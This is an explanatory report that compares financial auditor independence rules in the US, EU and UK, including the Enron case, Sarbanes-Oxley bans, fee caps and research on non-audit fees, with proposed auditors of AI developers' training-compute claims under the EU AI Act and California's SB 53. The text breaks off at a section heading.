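# Financial auditor independence rules as a model for auditors of AI computing power

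## What would a compute auditor check, and why might it go easy on a client?

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's accounts so that investors and lenders who cannot see the books can rely on the published figures. The company normally pays for the audit, which gives the accountant a reason to be lenient with a client they want to keep. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have responded with rules on auditor independence. Audit firms may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit, the people in charge of an audit must be replaced after some years, staff must wait before they move between auditor and client, and public bodies inspect the audit firms.

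Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now report how much computing power they used to train a model, and this figure raises the same difficulty. Some laws apply only above a set amount of computing power. A compute auditor would be an outside body that checks such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party working from evidence, of what an organisation does, records and claims. Verification is the narrower job of confirming one particular claim, and the paper's example is a training compute figure. That figure depends on a series of judgments, and a friendly auditor could decide each one in the client's favour.

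### Why the size of a training run matters in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. Regulators use it because models trained with more computation can generally do more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a developer can estimate the number before releasing the model, and that an outsider can in principle verify it without seeing trade secrets. The study also acknowledges that the link between training compute and capability has weakened as developers gain more from techniques applied after the main training run.

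Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's guidelines for providers (European Commission, 2025).

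This summer's amendments to the Act left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, shows. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts itself. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

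California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. In the version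 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analysed, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations instead.

### One training run, two answers

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. Chips never run at their peak for long, because they wait for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. The chip's data sheet lists its peak speed, which for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, is close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

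Suppose a developer runs 30,000 such chips for 120 days. That is 10,368,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 3.11 × 10^26 operations. At 30% utilisation the training compute is 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, under California's line. At 35% it is 1.09 × 10^26, over it. The crossing point lies a little above 32%. Both percentages are ordinary ones, and a gap of five points decides whether SB 53 covers the model. (In the EU the question would not arise. The same chips would pass 10^25 in under two weeks.)

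Other inputs can do the same work. If the true utilisation was 35%, leaving out 2,500 chips or ten days also brings the total back under the line:

| Chips | Days | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 120 | 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30,000 | 120 | 35% | 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 27,500 | 120 | 35% | 9.98 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30,000 | 110 | 35% | 9.98 × 10^25 FLOP |

Peak speed depends on numerical precision, and chips typically do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission wants developers to count all operations equally whatever the precision, so a developer that trained partly in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed for the whole run, without adjusting utilisation, would report too little compute.

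The guidelines' other method estimates training compute from the model's design. For typical large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trained on. In one of the Commission's examples, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. This would expose gross misreporting, and they treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. But they also note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes the comparison much too coarse to settle the example, where the gap between 30% and 35% utilisation is a factor of 1.17.

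An auditor would have to check the utilisation logs for the whole run, the measured speed of training, and the hardware's specifications at the precision the developer used. Compute accounting keeps such records systematically, tracking which chips ran which jobs and for how long.

EU rules let a provider estimate training compute by any method, provided that in its best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be within tolerance even if the true number were 1.17 × 10^25. This tolerance is reasonable, since providers often have to estimate before training ends, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. Still, an auditor who wanted to please a client near the threshold could accept the client's best judgment without signing anything false.

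### Which computation counts

Someone also has to decide what to include in the total. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out evaluations, exploratory research that only taught the staff something, failed experiments in generating data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

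Providers can easily miscount the compute behind synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. They must count the compute used to generate the data if it is not publicly accessible, but not if it is. The count includes discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

Suppose a team abandons a large training run halfway. The run counts towards the compute total if the team started the final model from the half-trained weights, but it is excluded as an experiment if the team only learned lessons from it. An outsider could hardly tell from the finished model which happened. The evidence is in the developer's job records, under labels that its staff chose.

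Careful people disagree about how much compute to count when a developer combines existing models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that builds ten models, each of 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. By default they would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that this could let a developer hide compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider includes the compute behind all the weights it combined, which gives 10^26 FLOP. An auditor without a fixed rule could find respectable support for either figure.

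A developer might also leave a training run undeclared. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from under-reporting, and it is probably the harder one, because checking a declared figure more carefully does not help. xAI had 100,000 H100 chips in one cluster in Memphis by July 2024. At 35% utilisation, a cluster that size passes 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days and 10^26 in about 33. An auditor that sees only the chips the developer chooses to show cannot rule out an undeclared run of a few days on other chips.

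### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants consider an auditor independent in fact if it is unbiased, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt its impartiality. Appearance matters because outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's motives, and with compute they cannot inspect the logs either. Accountants also classify threats to independence by cause, and four of these threats apply to compute auditors with little change.

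A self-interest threat is the risk that an auditor softens a finding to protect its income or investments. In the example above, suppose the logs are patchy and both 30% and 35% look defensible. If the auditor settles on 35%, its client becomes subject to a new law and may look for a different auditor next year. Owning shares in the client creates the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the audits.

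Self-review is the risk that an auditor must judge its own work. For example, the audit firm might have built the developer's compute accounting system, including the rule that tags certain jobs as "exploratory". If that rule is wrong, the firm can't report the error without admitting its own mistake.

Familiarity is a slower problem, in which a long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting. For example, an engineer on her sixth annual visit to the same cluster team might accept their claim that utilisation "always runs at about 30%" without checking the logs. Compute auditing may be especially prone to this because the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose need a lead auditor who stays for several years.

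An advocacy threat arises when an auditor has taken a client's side in dealings with others. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold may still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. An audit firm that drafted this argument, or lobbied with the developer for a higher threshold, would find it awkward to report later that the developer had undercounted its compute.

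Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict, because an auditor that regulators no longer believe has little to sell. Brundage and colleagues base much of their case for independent auditors on this incentive. Whether it outweighs the pressure to go easy on clients is an empirical question, and the long record on it comes from financial auditing.

### How far compute audits exist today

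They mostly do not, at least in a form that would catch the errors described above. Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four assurance levels, and the differences between them are large for compute.

At the lowest level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level, it works for months and sees compute allocation records and samples of training logs. These would help it check a declared figure but would not reveal undisclosed training runs, and the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Full compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of what ran where, comes in only at the third level. In January 2026, the paper estimated that this might be ready "possibly early 2027" if significant investment began soon.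 The fourth level, built to withstand deliberate deception, might follow late in 2027.

They say that compute accounting is technically hard, and that at the lower levels auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. They recommend those same levels for now, the lowest for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. California's new law won't make companies move faster, because its drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

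This limits what independence rules can do. At the lowest level, even an auditor with no ties to its client would be repeating the developer's number. The rules start to matter when the auditor has logs to interpret.

### Two auditors with something else to sell

Two arrangements make the conflict of interest clear. Both could arise naturally, because the firms best equipped to check compute are likely to have other business with the developers.

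An audit firm that also sells safety consulting might help a developer write its risk policies, prepare its filings or set up its compute records, and then check the compute figure. Both jobs need similar technical skills, which few people have. The main dangers are self-review and self-interest, and self-interest grows with the size of the consulting contract. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a lowest-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit around $1 million or more. A consulting contract could easily be worth more than that. Independence rules ban financial auditors from selling some services of this kind to audit clients.

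The other candidate for auditor is a cloud company that rents out the chips. It is well placed to do the job because it already collects data on its customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this data to check what developers report. However, the data gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run unless the cloud company combines several kinds of measurement, and it would be incomplete if a developer split its work among several providers. The lack of independence is a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues warn that the check is less useful where the developer and cloud company are closely integrated or belong to the same firm. Even a separate cloud company would have a lot of money at stake. The run in the worked example uses 86.4 million chip-hours, so at an assumed price of one dollar per chip-hour, the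 cloud company would collect about $86 million from the developer it was checking.

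## Which other services may a financial auditor not sell to its client?

### What Arthur Andersen sold to Enron

Much of the present law on this question dates from the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company. For 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms that audited most large companies, and Enron was among its biggest clients.

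During the 1990s Andersen took over much of Enron's internal audit, the checks that a company normally runs on its own records and controls. It also did tax work and consulting, and advised Enron on the partnerships that kept debts and losses out of the company's accounts. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported in 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships. As auditor, Andersen then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for them properly.

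In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to one partner's email summarizing the meeting, they asked whether the fees alone might look like an independence problem and agreed that the nature of the fees mattered more than their size. They thought Enron might one day pay $100 million a year.

That November Enron restated several years of accounts, removing more than $500 million of reported profit, and on 2 December 2001 it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. By September it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained.

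Enron is weaker evidence against consulting than people often assume. Nobody showed that the $27 million made the audit lenient, and some of that money paid for tax and other work that auditors had done for decades. A firm that sold Enron only the audit would still have had $25 million a year to lose. The partnership advice is more damning, because there Andersen was auditing its own work, regardless of what it charged. Studies that compare many companies, covered in the next section, are a better test of whether bans help. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without waiting for such studies. WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a multibillion-dollar fraud in June 2002, and President Bush signed the act on 30 July.

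### The SEC's rule of 2000

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, decides when a public company's auditor counts as independent. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force from 5 February 2001, made companies tell shareholders what they paid their auditors for other services. Investors could see what Enron paid its auditor only because of this rule, which was a few weeks old at the time. The rule also named certain services that would make an auditor lose its independence if it sold them to an audit client.

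The SEC was reacting to a change in the business of the large firms. Consulting and similar services brought in 13% of their revenue in 1981 and about half in 1999, when the Big Five earned more than $15 billion from these services in the United States. Between 1993 and 1999 this revenue grew by an average of 26% a year, while audit revenue grew by 9% a year.

Most of the largest firms' public audit clients still paid more for the audit than for consulting. The share that paid more for consulting was 1% in 1984 and 4.6% in 1999, and the SEC stressed that it had more than tripled in two years. Much of the firms' consulting revenue came from companies they did not audit.

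Almost 3,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and the SEC heard nearly 100 witnesses over four days. Some wanted a total ban on selling other services to audit clients, while others wanted no rule at all. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to oppose the proposed limits, arguing that Andersen's combined internal and external audit had improved Enron's controls. The SEC chose to ban specific services, reasoning that some threaten independence much more than others and that it should restrict only what it had to in order to keep investors' confidence. For example, an auditor may not value something for a client if the result is likely to be material to the accounts or if the auditor will have to audit it, but other valuations remain possible.

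Behind the list is a general test. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The SEC took care to say that this is an objective test, and that a stray suspicion on somebody's part would not meet it. To apply the test, the SEC first considers whether a service or relationship

- gives the auditor and the client a mutual or a conflicting interest,
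- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work,
- makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The SEC had wanted these four principles in the rule itself. Commenters objected that they were too general to apply to particular cases, so the SEC moved them to an introductory note, where they serve as guidance. They still matter because they cover services that the rule does not list.

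The 2000 rule still let an audit firm design a client's financial software if the client's managers took responsibility for it, and do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. Congress removed both exceptions in 2002.

### The services that Congress banned in 2002

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from selling eight kinds of service to a public company while auditing that company. The firm may still sell them to companies it does not audit. Five of the eight would put the firm's own work into the accounts it has to check.

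Bookkeeping is the simplest of these services. If the audit firm records the client's transactions and prepares its accounts, it then audits its own figures.

Designing or installing financial information systems is a less obvious case. Suppose the audit firm's consultants set up software that records a sale when the customer orders, although the customer can still cancel. The auditors draw their samples from that software, so they may never notice the error, and if they do, they have to report their colleagues' mistake.

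The ban on appraisals and valuations also covers fairness opinions, which state whether the price in a merger is fair, and reports on the value of assets exchanged for shares. If a company valued a factory at $80 million in its accounts because the audit firm's valuation team arrived at that number, the firm would be auditing its own estimate. Actuarial services pose a similar problem. Actuaries estimate what an insurer will pay in claims or what a company will owe its pensioners, and small changes in their assumptions about lifespans or interest rates can change the result a lot.

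The fifth prohibited service is outsourced internal audit, which Andersen did for Enron. An outside auditor has to decide how far it can trust the client's internal controls, and it can do less testing where the controls are good. If the same firm runs the checks on those controls, it has a reason to judge them favorably. Internal audit is also part of how managers run a company, so a firm that does it starts to act as management.

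The SEC's 2003 rules allow an exception for these five services when it is reasonable to conclude that the firm will not have to audit the results. For instance, a firm might keep the books of a client's sister company if that company's figures never enter the accounts the firm audits.

One prohibited category covers management functions and human resources. An auditor who makes business decisions for the client will later have to judge the results. Recruitment causes a longer-lasting problem, because an audit firm that searched for and recommended the finance director will find it awkward to report that the director is hiding losses.

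A financial auditor may not act as its client's broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banker, because the two would then share an interest. A firm that sells the client's shares does better when investors like the company, and a critical audit report would discourage them.

Finally, the auditor may not provide legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit, such as testifying for the client in a lawsuit. Arguing the client's side conflicts with the auditor's duty to people outside the company. The SEC had already quoted the Supreme Court's warning that an audit could lose its value if investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate.

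Congress also let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the same Act set up to inspect audit firms, add services to the list. The PCAOB has used this power sparingly, mostly against tax work. In 2005 it adopted rules that bar auditors from charging clients a share of the tax saved, marketing aggressive tax schemes to them, or doing the personal taxes of the clients' senior finance staff.

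The list of banned services does not include ordinary tax work. An audit firm in the United States can still prepare the tax return of a company it audits and advise the company on tax, although the resulting tax charge appears in the accounts the firm audits. By the reasoning behind the other bans, much of this work looks like self-review, but accounting firms had combined it with audits for decades, and Congress let the client's directors decide whether to allow it.

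### Approval, disclosure and partners' pay

Those directors sit on the audit committee, the group of independent directors that hires and oversees a company's auditor. Under Section 202, the committee must approve in advance every service the auditor will provide, including permitted ones such as tax advice. It may delegate this to one or more of its independent members, who then report back to the others. Services that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the time are exempt from advance approval if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year and the committee approves them before the audit ends.

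One weakness of pre-approval is that the client consents to the conflict, while outsiders who rely on the accounts have no say. Audit committee members have a duty to shareholders and may be more cautious than the managers who want to buy the service. But they also know that the current auditor understands the company and can often do the work faster and more cheaply than another firm.

Outsiders can see what a company pays its auditor. The 2000 rule made companies report audit fees, fees for financial information systems and everything else, which is why Enron's $27 million appeared as a single figure. Since 2003, companies have had to report two years of fees in four categories: audit, audit-related work, tax, and all other. Readers can now tell a company that buys a lot of tax advice from one that buys a lot of consulting, and shareholders can consider this when they vote on the auditor.

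Approval and disclosure do not affect what an individual partner gains from a sale. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) restricts that gain. An accounting firm loses its independence from a client if it pays an audit partner for selling that client anything other than audit, review and attest services. (Attest services are other formal reports on a client's claims, such as a report on its controls.) Before this rule, a firm could set a partner a sales target for consulting and also let that partner make the final decision on the client's accounts.

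The rule still lets the partner share in the profits of the whole firm, including what the consultants earn from the client. In a firm with thousands of partners, one contract makes little difference to each partner's share, so the SEC probably removed the stronger part of the incentive. One contract would make a much larger difference in a small firm, but the rule exempts firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five public audit clients.

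### The EU's longer list and its 70% cap

The European Union combined a list of banned services with a limit on fees. *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) has applied since June 2016 to the auditors of public-interest entities, the EU's term for listed companies, banks and insurers. Article 5 contains the list, which the United Kingdom kept, with amendments, when it left the EU. The ban applies to every firm in the auditor's international network, and it covers services sold to the client's parent company and subsidiaries as well as to the client.

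The EU list includes most of the American categories but goes further. It bans preparing tax forms, calculating tax and giving tax advice. It also bans payroll services, which the American list does not name, and work on the client's financing, capital structure and investment strategy. Its human resources ban extends to designing the client's organisation and controlling its costs. Member states may relax the bans on valuations and most tax services where these have no material effect on the accounts, so the tax rules differ between countries.

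The EU ban runs from the start of the financial year under audit until the auditor issues its report. For internal controls, risk management procedures and financial IT systems, it starts a year earlier. For example, a firm that audits a company's 2027 accounts and signs its report in March 2028 may not keep the company's books from 1 January 2027 until it issues the report, or design the company's financial controls from 1 January 2026 until then.

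The extra year makes sense because bookkeeping ends when the year's books close, but a control system installed in 2026 is still running in 2027. One year is a compromise, because a system installed in 2025 will probably be running in 2027 too, and the firm that built it could legally audit the company that year.

For services that are not on the list, Article 5 requires the audit committee's approval after it has assessed the threats to independence. Article 4 then limits the total. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for such services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. If the audit fees were €0.5 million, €0.6 million and €0.7 million, the calculation is

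(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

so the auditor may charge up to €0.42 million for other services in the fourth year. Services that the law requires the auditor to provide do not count.

The formula discourages a firm from bidding low for the audit and making up the money on consulting, because an average audit fee of €0.3 million limits other work to €0.21 million. But a firm can also raise its limit by charging more for the audit. For example, adding €0.1 million to each of three €0.6 million audit fees raises the limit from €0.42 million to €0.49 million.

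Auditors can also avoid the cap on fees for permitted work. It applies only after three consecutive years of such sales, so a new auditor can sell unlimited permitted work in its first three years, and a year without any sales restarts the count. Article 5 binds the auditor's whole network, but the cap in Article 4 counts only the audit firm's own fees. A sister firm in another country can therefore earn more from the client without those fees counting toward the cap, unless national rules are stricter.

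### Four ways to draw the line

The United Kingdom has since tried two more designs. In one, the 2019 Ethical Standard from its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, replaced the list of banned services with a list of permitted ones for auditors of public-interest entities. The permitted services are close to auditing, such as reviewing half-year accounts, reporting to a regulator or reporting on a prospectus. All other services are banned, without anyone having to identify what is wrong with them.

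In 2020 the council also asked the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of the business by June 2024. Each audit practice remains part of the same firm but has its own accounts and an audit board with a majority of independent members. The council wanted to stop consulting profits from supporting the auditors' pay, so the profits that go to audit partners should not persistently exceed what the audit practice itself contributes.

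The designs are easier to compare when each is applied alone to the same cases. In these cases, a client pays an average audit fee of €0.6 million, and its auditor has sold it other services for three years. The auditor is now considering one further contract.

| May the auditor sell this? | List of banned services | List of permitted services | 70% fee cap | Separation within the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
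| Security tests of the client's online shop, €5 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Valuation of a subsidiary for the accounts, €100,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new kind of service that no regulator has foreseen, €300,000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Andersen's partners had agreed that the nature of the fees mattered more than their size, and a list of banned services reflects the same view. Such a list bans valuations, where the auditor would clearly be reviewing its own work, but allows a contract worth more than eight times the audit fee. A cap on fees for other services would block a contract that large but could allow a small valuation.

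Enron's figures show why the EU uses both a fee cap and a list of banned services. If Enron's average audit fee had been $25 million, a 70% cap would have allowed $17.5 million of other work, so Andersen would have had to give up about $9.5 million of its $27 million. It could still have kept the $5.7 million of partnership advice. The EU's ban on services linked to a client's financing and capital structure would probably have stopped that advice. No item on the American list plainly covers it, so the SEC would have had to rely on its principles.

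If the rules list permitted services rather than banned ones, the regulator does not have to predict what firms will invent. This helps in a new field, where any list of dangerous services is sure to be incomplete. However, harmless work stays illegal until the regulator approves it. The SEC objected to a total ban in 2000 because many services pose little risk, and that objection applies here too. Clients also pay twice when they must hire a second firm to learn what the auditor already knows.

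Separation looks the weakest in the table because it doesn't by itself forbid any sales. It changes who profits from them. An audit partner whose pay depends on the audit practice has less reason to worry about a colleague's consulting contract, though she still works under the same brand and could still lose the same audit fee.

Andersen's history suggests that a separation between auditing and consulting has to be maintained. In 1989 it split its consulting business off into a sister firm, Andersen Consulting, but the auditing side then built up a new consulting practice. The two fell out over the competition, and in 2000 an arbitrator let Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) leave altogether. The $27 million of non-audit work for Enron dates from that same year. More recently, EY, one of today's four largest accounting firms, planned to split its auditing and consulting into separate companies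 but abandoned the plan in 2023 after its partners could not agree on the terms.

The EU and the UK each combine several of these designs. The US relies on a list backed by principles and has no cap.

### The loosening of 2020 and the current review

The SEC last changed its rules in October 2020, when it loosened them. It left the eight banned services unchanged but applied the bans to fewer companies and a shorter period. Mondaq's *SEC proposes updating auditor independence framework* summarises the original proposal, which the final rule followed in most respects.

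The change to affiliates is the most important for services. An auditor must be independent of its client's affiliates as well as the client, and before 2020 these included every company under common control with it. If a private equity fund owned 60 companies, a firm that audited one of them for the SEC's purposes could not recruit executives for any of the other 59. Now the ban applies to a sister company only if both it and the audit client are material to the fund. The SEC argued that a contract with a small and distant sister company is unlikely to sway an auditor, and that firms were spending a lot of effort tracking such companies. The risk is that deciding what is material gives the firm another judgment to make about its own conflicts.

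The SEC also shortened the look-back for American companies that file with it for the first time. Their accounts may cover three years, and their auditor formerly had to meet the SEC's rules for every year covered. The auditor now has to meet those rules only for the most recent year, provided that it met the profession's own, milder standards in the earlier years. So a firm that kept a start-up's books two years before a stock market listing may be able to audit the start-up's accounts for the listing. The EU, by contrast, added a year to its ban on work on controls.

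The 2020 rule also made smaller changes. Student loans and small consumer debts owed to a client no longer compromise an auditor's independence. The SEC's ban on business relationships with a client's large shareholders now covers only those with significant influence over the client. If a merger turns a consulting customer into an affiliate of an audit client, the auditor has up to six months to end the conflict, provided it complied with the rules before the merger and had proper controls.

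In December 2025, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said that his staff were starting to explore whether the independence framework needed updating, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). His reasons were that companies and auditors are adopting AI and that private equity and venture capital investors are buying into audit firms. These investors bring in money for new technology, but they may also own companies that the firm audits or would like to audit. Hohl spoke for his office, and his remarks did not bind the Commission.

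Journalists took this as a plan to weaken the rules, and Hohl has denied it more than once. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that he told a conference on 4 June 2026 that "nothing could be further from the truth". It is a little hard to tell how much he thinks is wrong with the rules. He called them "fairly clear" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal's CFO Journal, according to a summary by the New York State Society of CPAs (NYSSCPA). In June he said that they could be very complex to apply to particular transactions, that a wrong answer was costly for both company and auditor, and that his staff spent a lot of time answering such questions.

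His more interesting argument is that the independence rules can leave a company with no choice of auditor. Hohl described an audit committee member who had told him this was true of their company, and who called auditor choice "an investor protection issue". This could happen to a multinational that needs one of the four largest firms because only they have staff in all its countries. If one is its auditor, another designs its financial systems, and the other two run its internal audit and value its acquisitions, the company cannot replace a poor auditor without first ending one of the other contracts. In the EU, it may have to end the systems work a year ahead.

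This is a fair point about costs, but it doesn't follow that the bans should be narrower. The company chose to buy from all four firms, and it could keep one free as a possible next auditor. The underlying problem is that too few firms are big enough to do the audit. That problem would be worse among compute auditors, where Brundage and colleagues already expect a shortage of qualified people and a ban could leave a developer with nobody to hire.

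The reform has advanced slowly. In July 2026 the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's advocacy group, set out Hohl's three-step plan in its *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). SEC staff will first update their published answers to common questions, which Hohl says they last did about six years ago. The SEC will then work with the PCAOB to align the board's independence rules with its own. After that, the Commission may reopen its own rules, and Hohl said a proposal could come in 2027 at the earliest.

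The PCAOB step concerns ethics and independence standards that the board borrowed from the accounting profession when it started, more than twenty years ago. The board meant them to be temporary, and some now conflict with newer versions. Hohl said in May that the board could revise or rescind them, explaining that "They don't need their own rules" (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026). Rescinding them would leave the main bans in place, because those come from Section 201 and the SEC's rules. The SEC could redefine some of the eight services more narrowly, but only Congress can take one off the list.

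The board then asked the public to comment on its agenda for the first time. One project on the agenda was to consider whether the temporary standards need updating, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time*. On 1 October the board published updated agendas for its standards, research and rulemaking (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). On Hohl's timetable, the SEC's rules on what an auditor may sell will not change before next year.

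## Does banning other services make audits more honest?

Most researchers who have compared many companies have found little difference between the audits of clients that buy a lot of other services from their auditor and those of clients that buy hardly any. If the 2002 bans made audits more honest, the gain is too small or too rare to show up clearly in these comparisons. But the debate began with a study that did find a difference.

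### One study and its critics

The SEC's disclosure rule of 2000 gave researchers a large new set of fee data. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the notices that 3,074 non-financial companies filed ahead of their shareholder meetings between February and June 2001. The SEC had worked from data in which just over a quarter of audit clients bought other services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, but in the new filings more than 95% did. Other services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor, so Enron's share ($27 million out of $52 million) was ordinary.

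Frankel and colleagues then looked for signs of earnings management, the use of leeway in accounting rules to report the profit managers want. One sign is a profit that matches the stock analysts' average forecast exactly or beats it by one cent per share. Companies that paid high non-audit fees did this more often and fell just short of the forecast less often. Moving from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest, ranked by the non-audit share of total fees, raised a typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%, Nelson told MIT Sloan Management Review.

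The other main sign was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. They arise, for example, when a company sells on credit. Researchers predict a normal level from similar companies and call the rest abnormal, or discretionary. If a company has $12 million of accruals and the model predicts $9 million, the other $3 million may reflect its managers' choices or an unusual year. Companies that paid their auditors high non-audit fees tended to have larger discretionary accruals.

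In a third test, companies that bought more non-audit services were no more likely to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year. Nelson suggested that investors at the time cared more about forecasts, which is plausible, though she offered this explanation after seeing the result. Companies that paid high audit fees showed fewer signs of earnings management, so the size of the auditor's income can't be the only factor.

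Habib (2012), in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, writes that the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on this study. If so, Congress had some large-sample evidence, but it acted before journals published the replies.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the tests on a similar sample. They adjusted accruals for each company's performance, because a very good or bad year can produce unusual accruals without manipulation. With this adjustment, their accruals results differed from the original results, and they found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts. However, Habib's table of results still lists a significant link in their data between the non-audit share of fees and the absolute size of adjusted accruals, which counts choices that lower profit as well as those that raise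 it.

Reynolds, Deis and Francis (2004) studied 2,507 companies and took account of how fast their assets were growing. According to Habib, the link between buying advice and having larger accruals then disappeared. Fast-growing companies probably buy more advice and also have larger accruals, which would produce the link even if every auditor were honest.

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) uses a measure that depends more directly on the auditor, the going-concern opinion. Auditors must add this warning to the audit report when they doubt that a client can survive the coming year. Clients want to avoid the warnings, which can frighten lenders and help cause bankruptcy, so a lenient auditor should issue fewer of them. In a sample of 1,158 financially distressed companies, the warnings had no significant link with non-audit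 fees, audit fees or total fees. DeFond and colleagues thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to please clients. Geiger and Rama (2003), in *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, also found no link with non-audit fees among struggling manufacturers, but those that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning.

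The accounting researcher Jere Francis, quoted by Habib, noted that leading accounting journals rarely publish replications or findings of no effect, yet did so in this case. He believed that the original paper had upset the profession and that some academics sympathised. Francis co-authored one of the replies himself. The replies may still be right, and several use better controls than the original.

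### Restatements, and a surprise about tax

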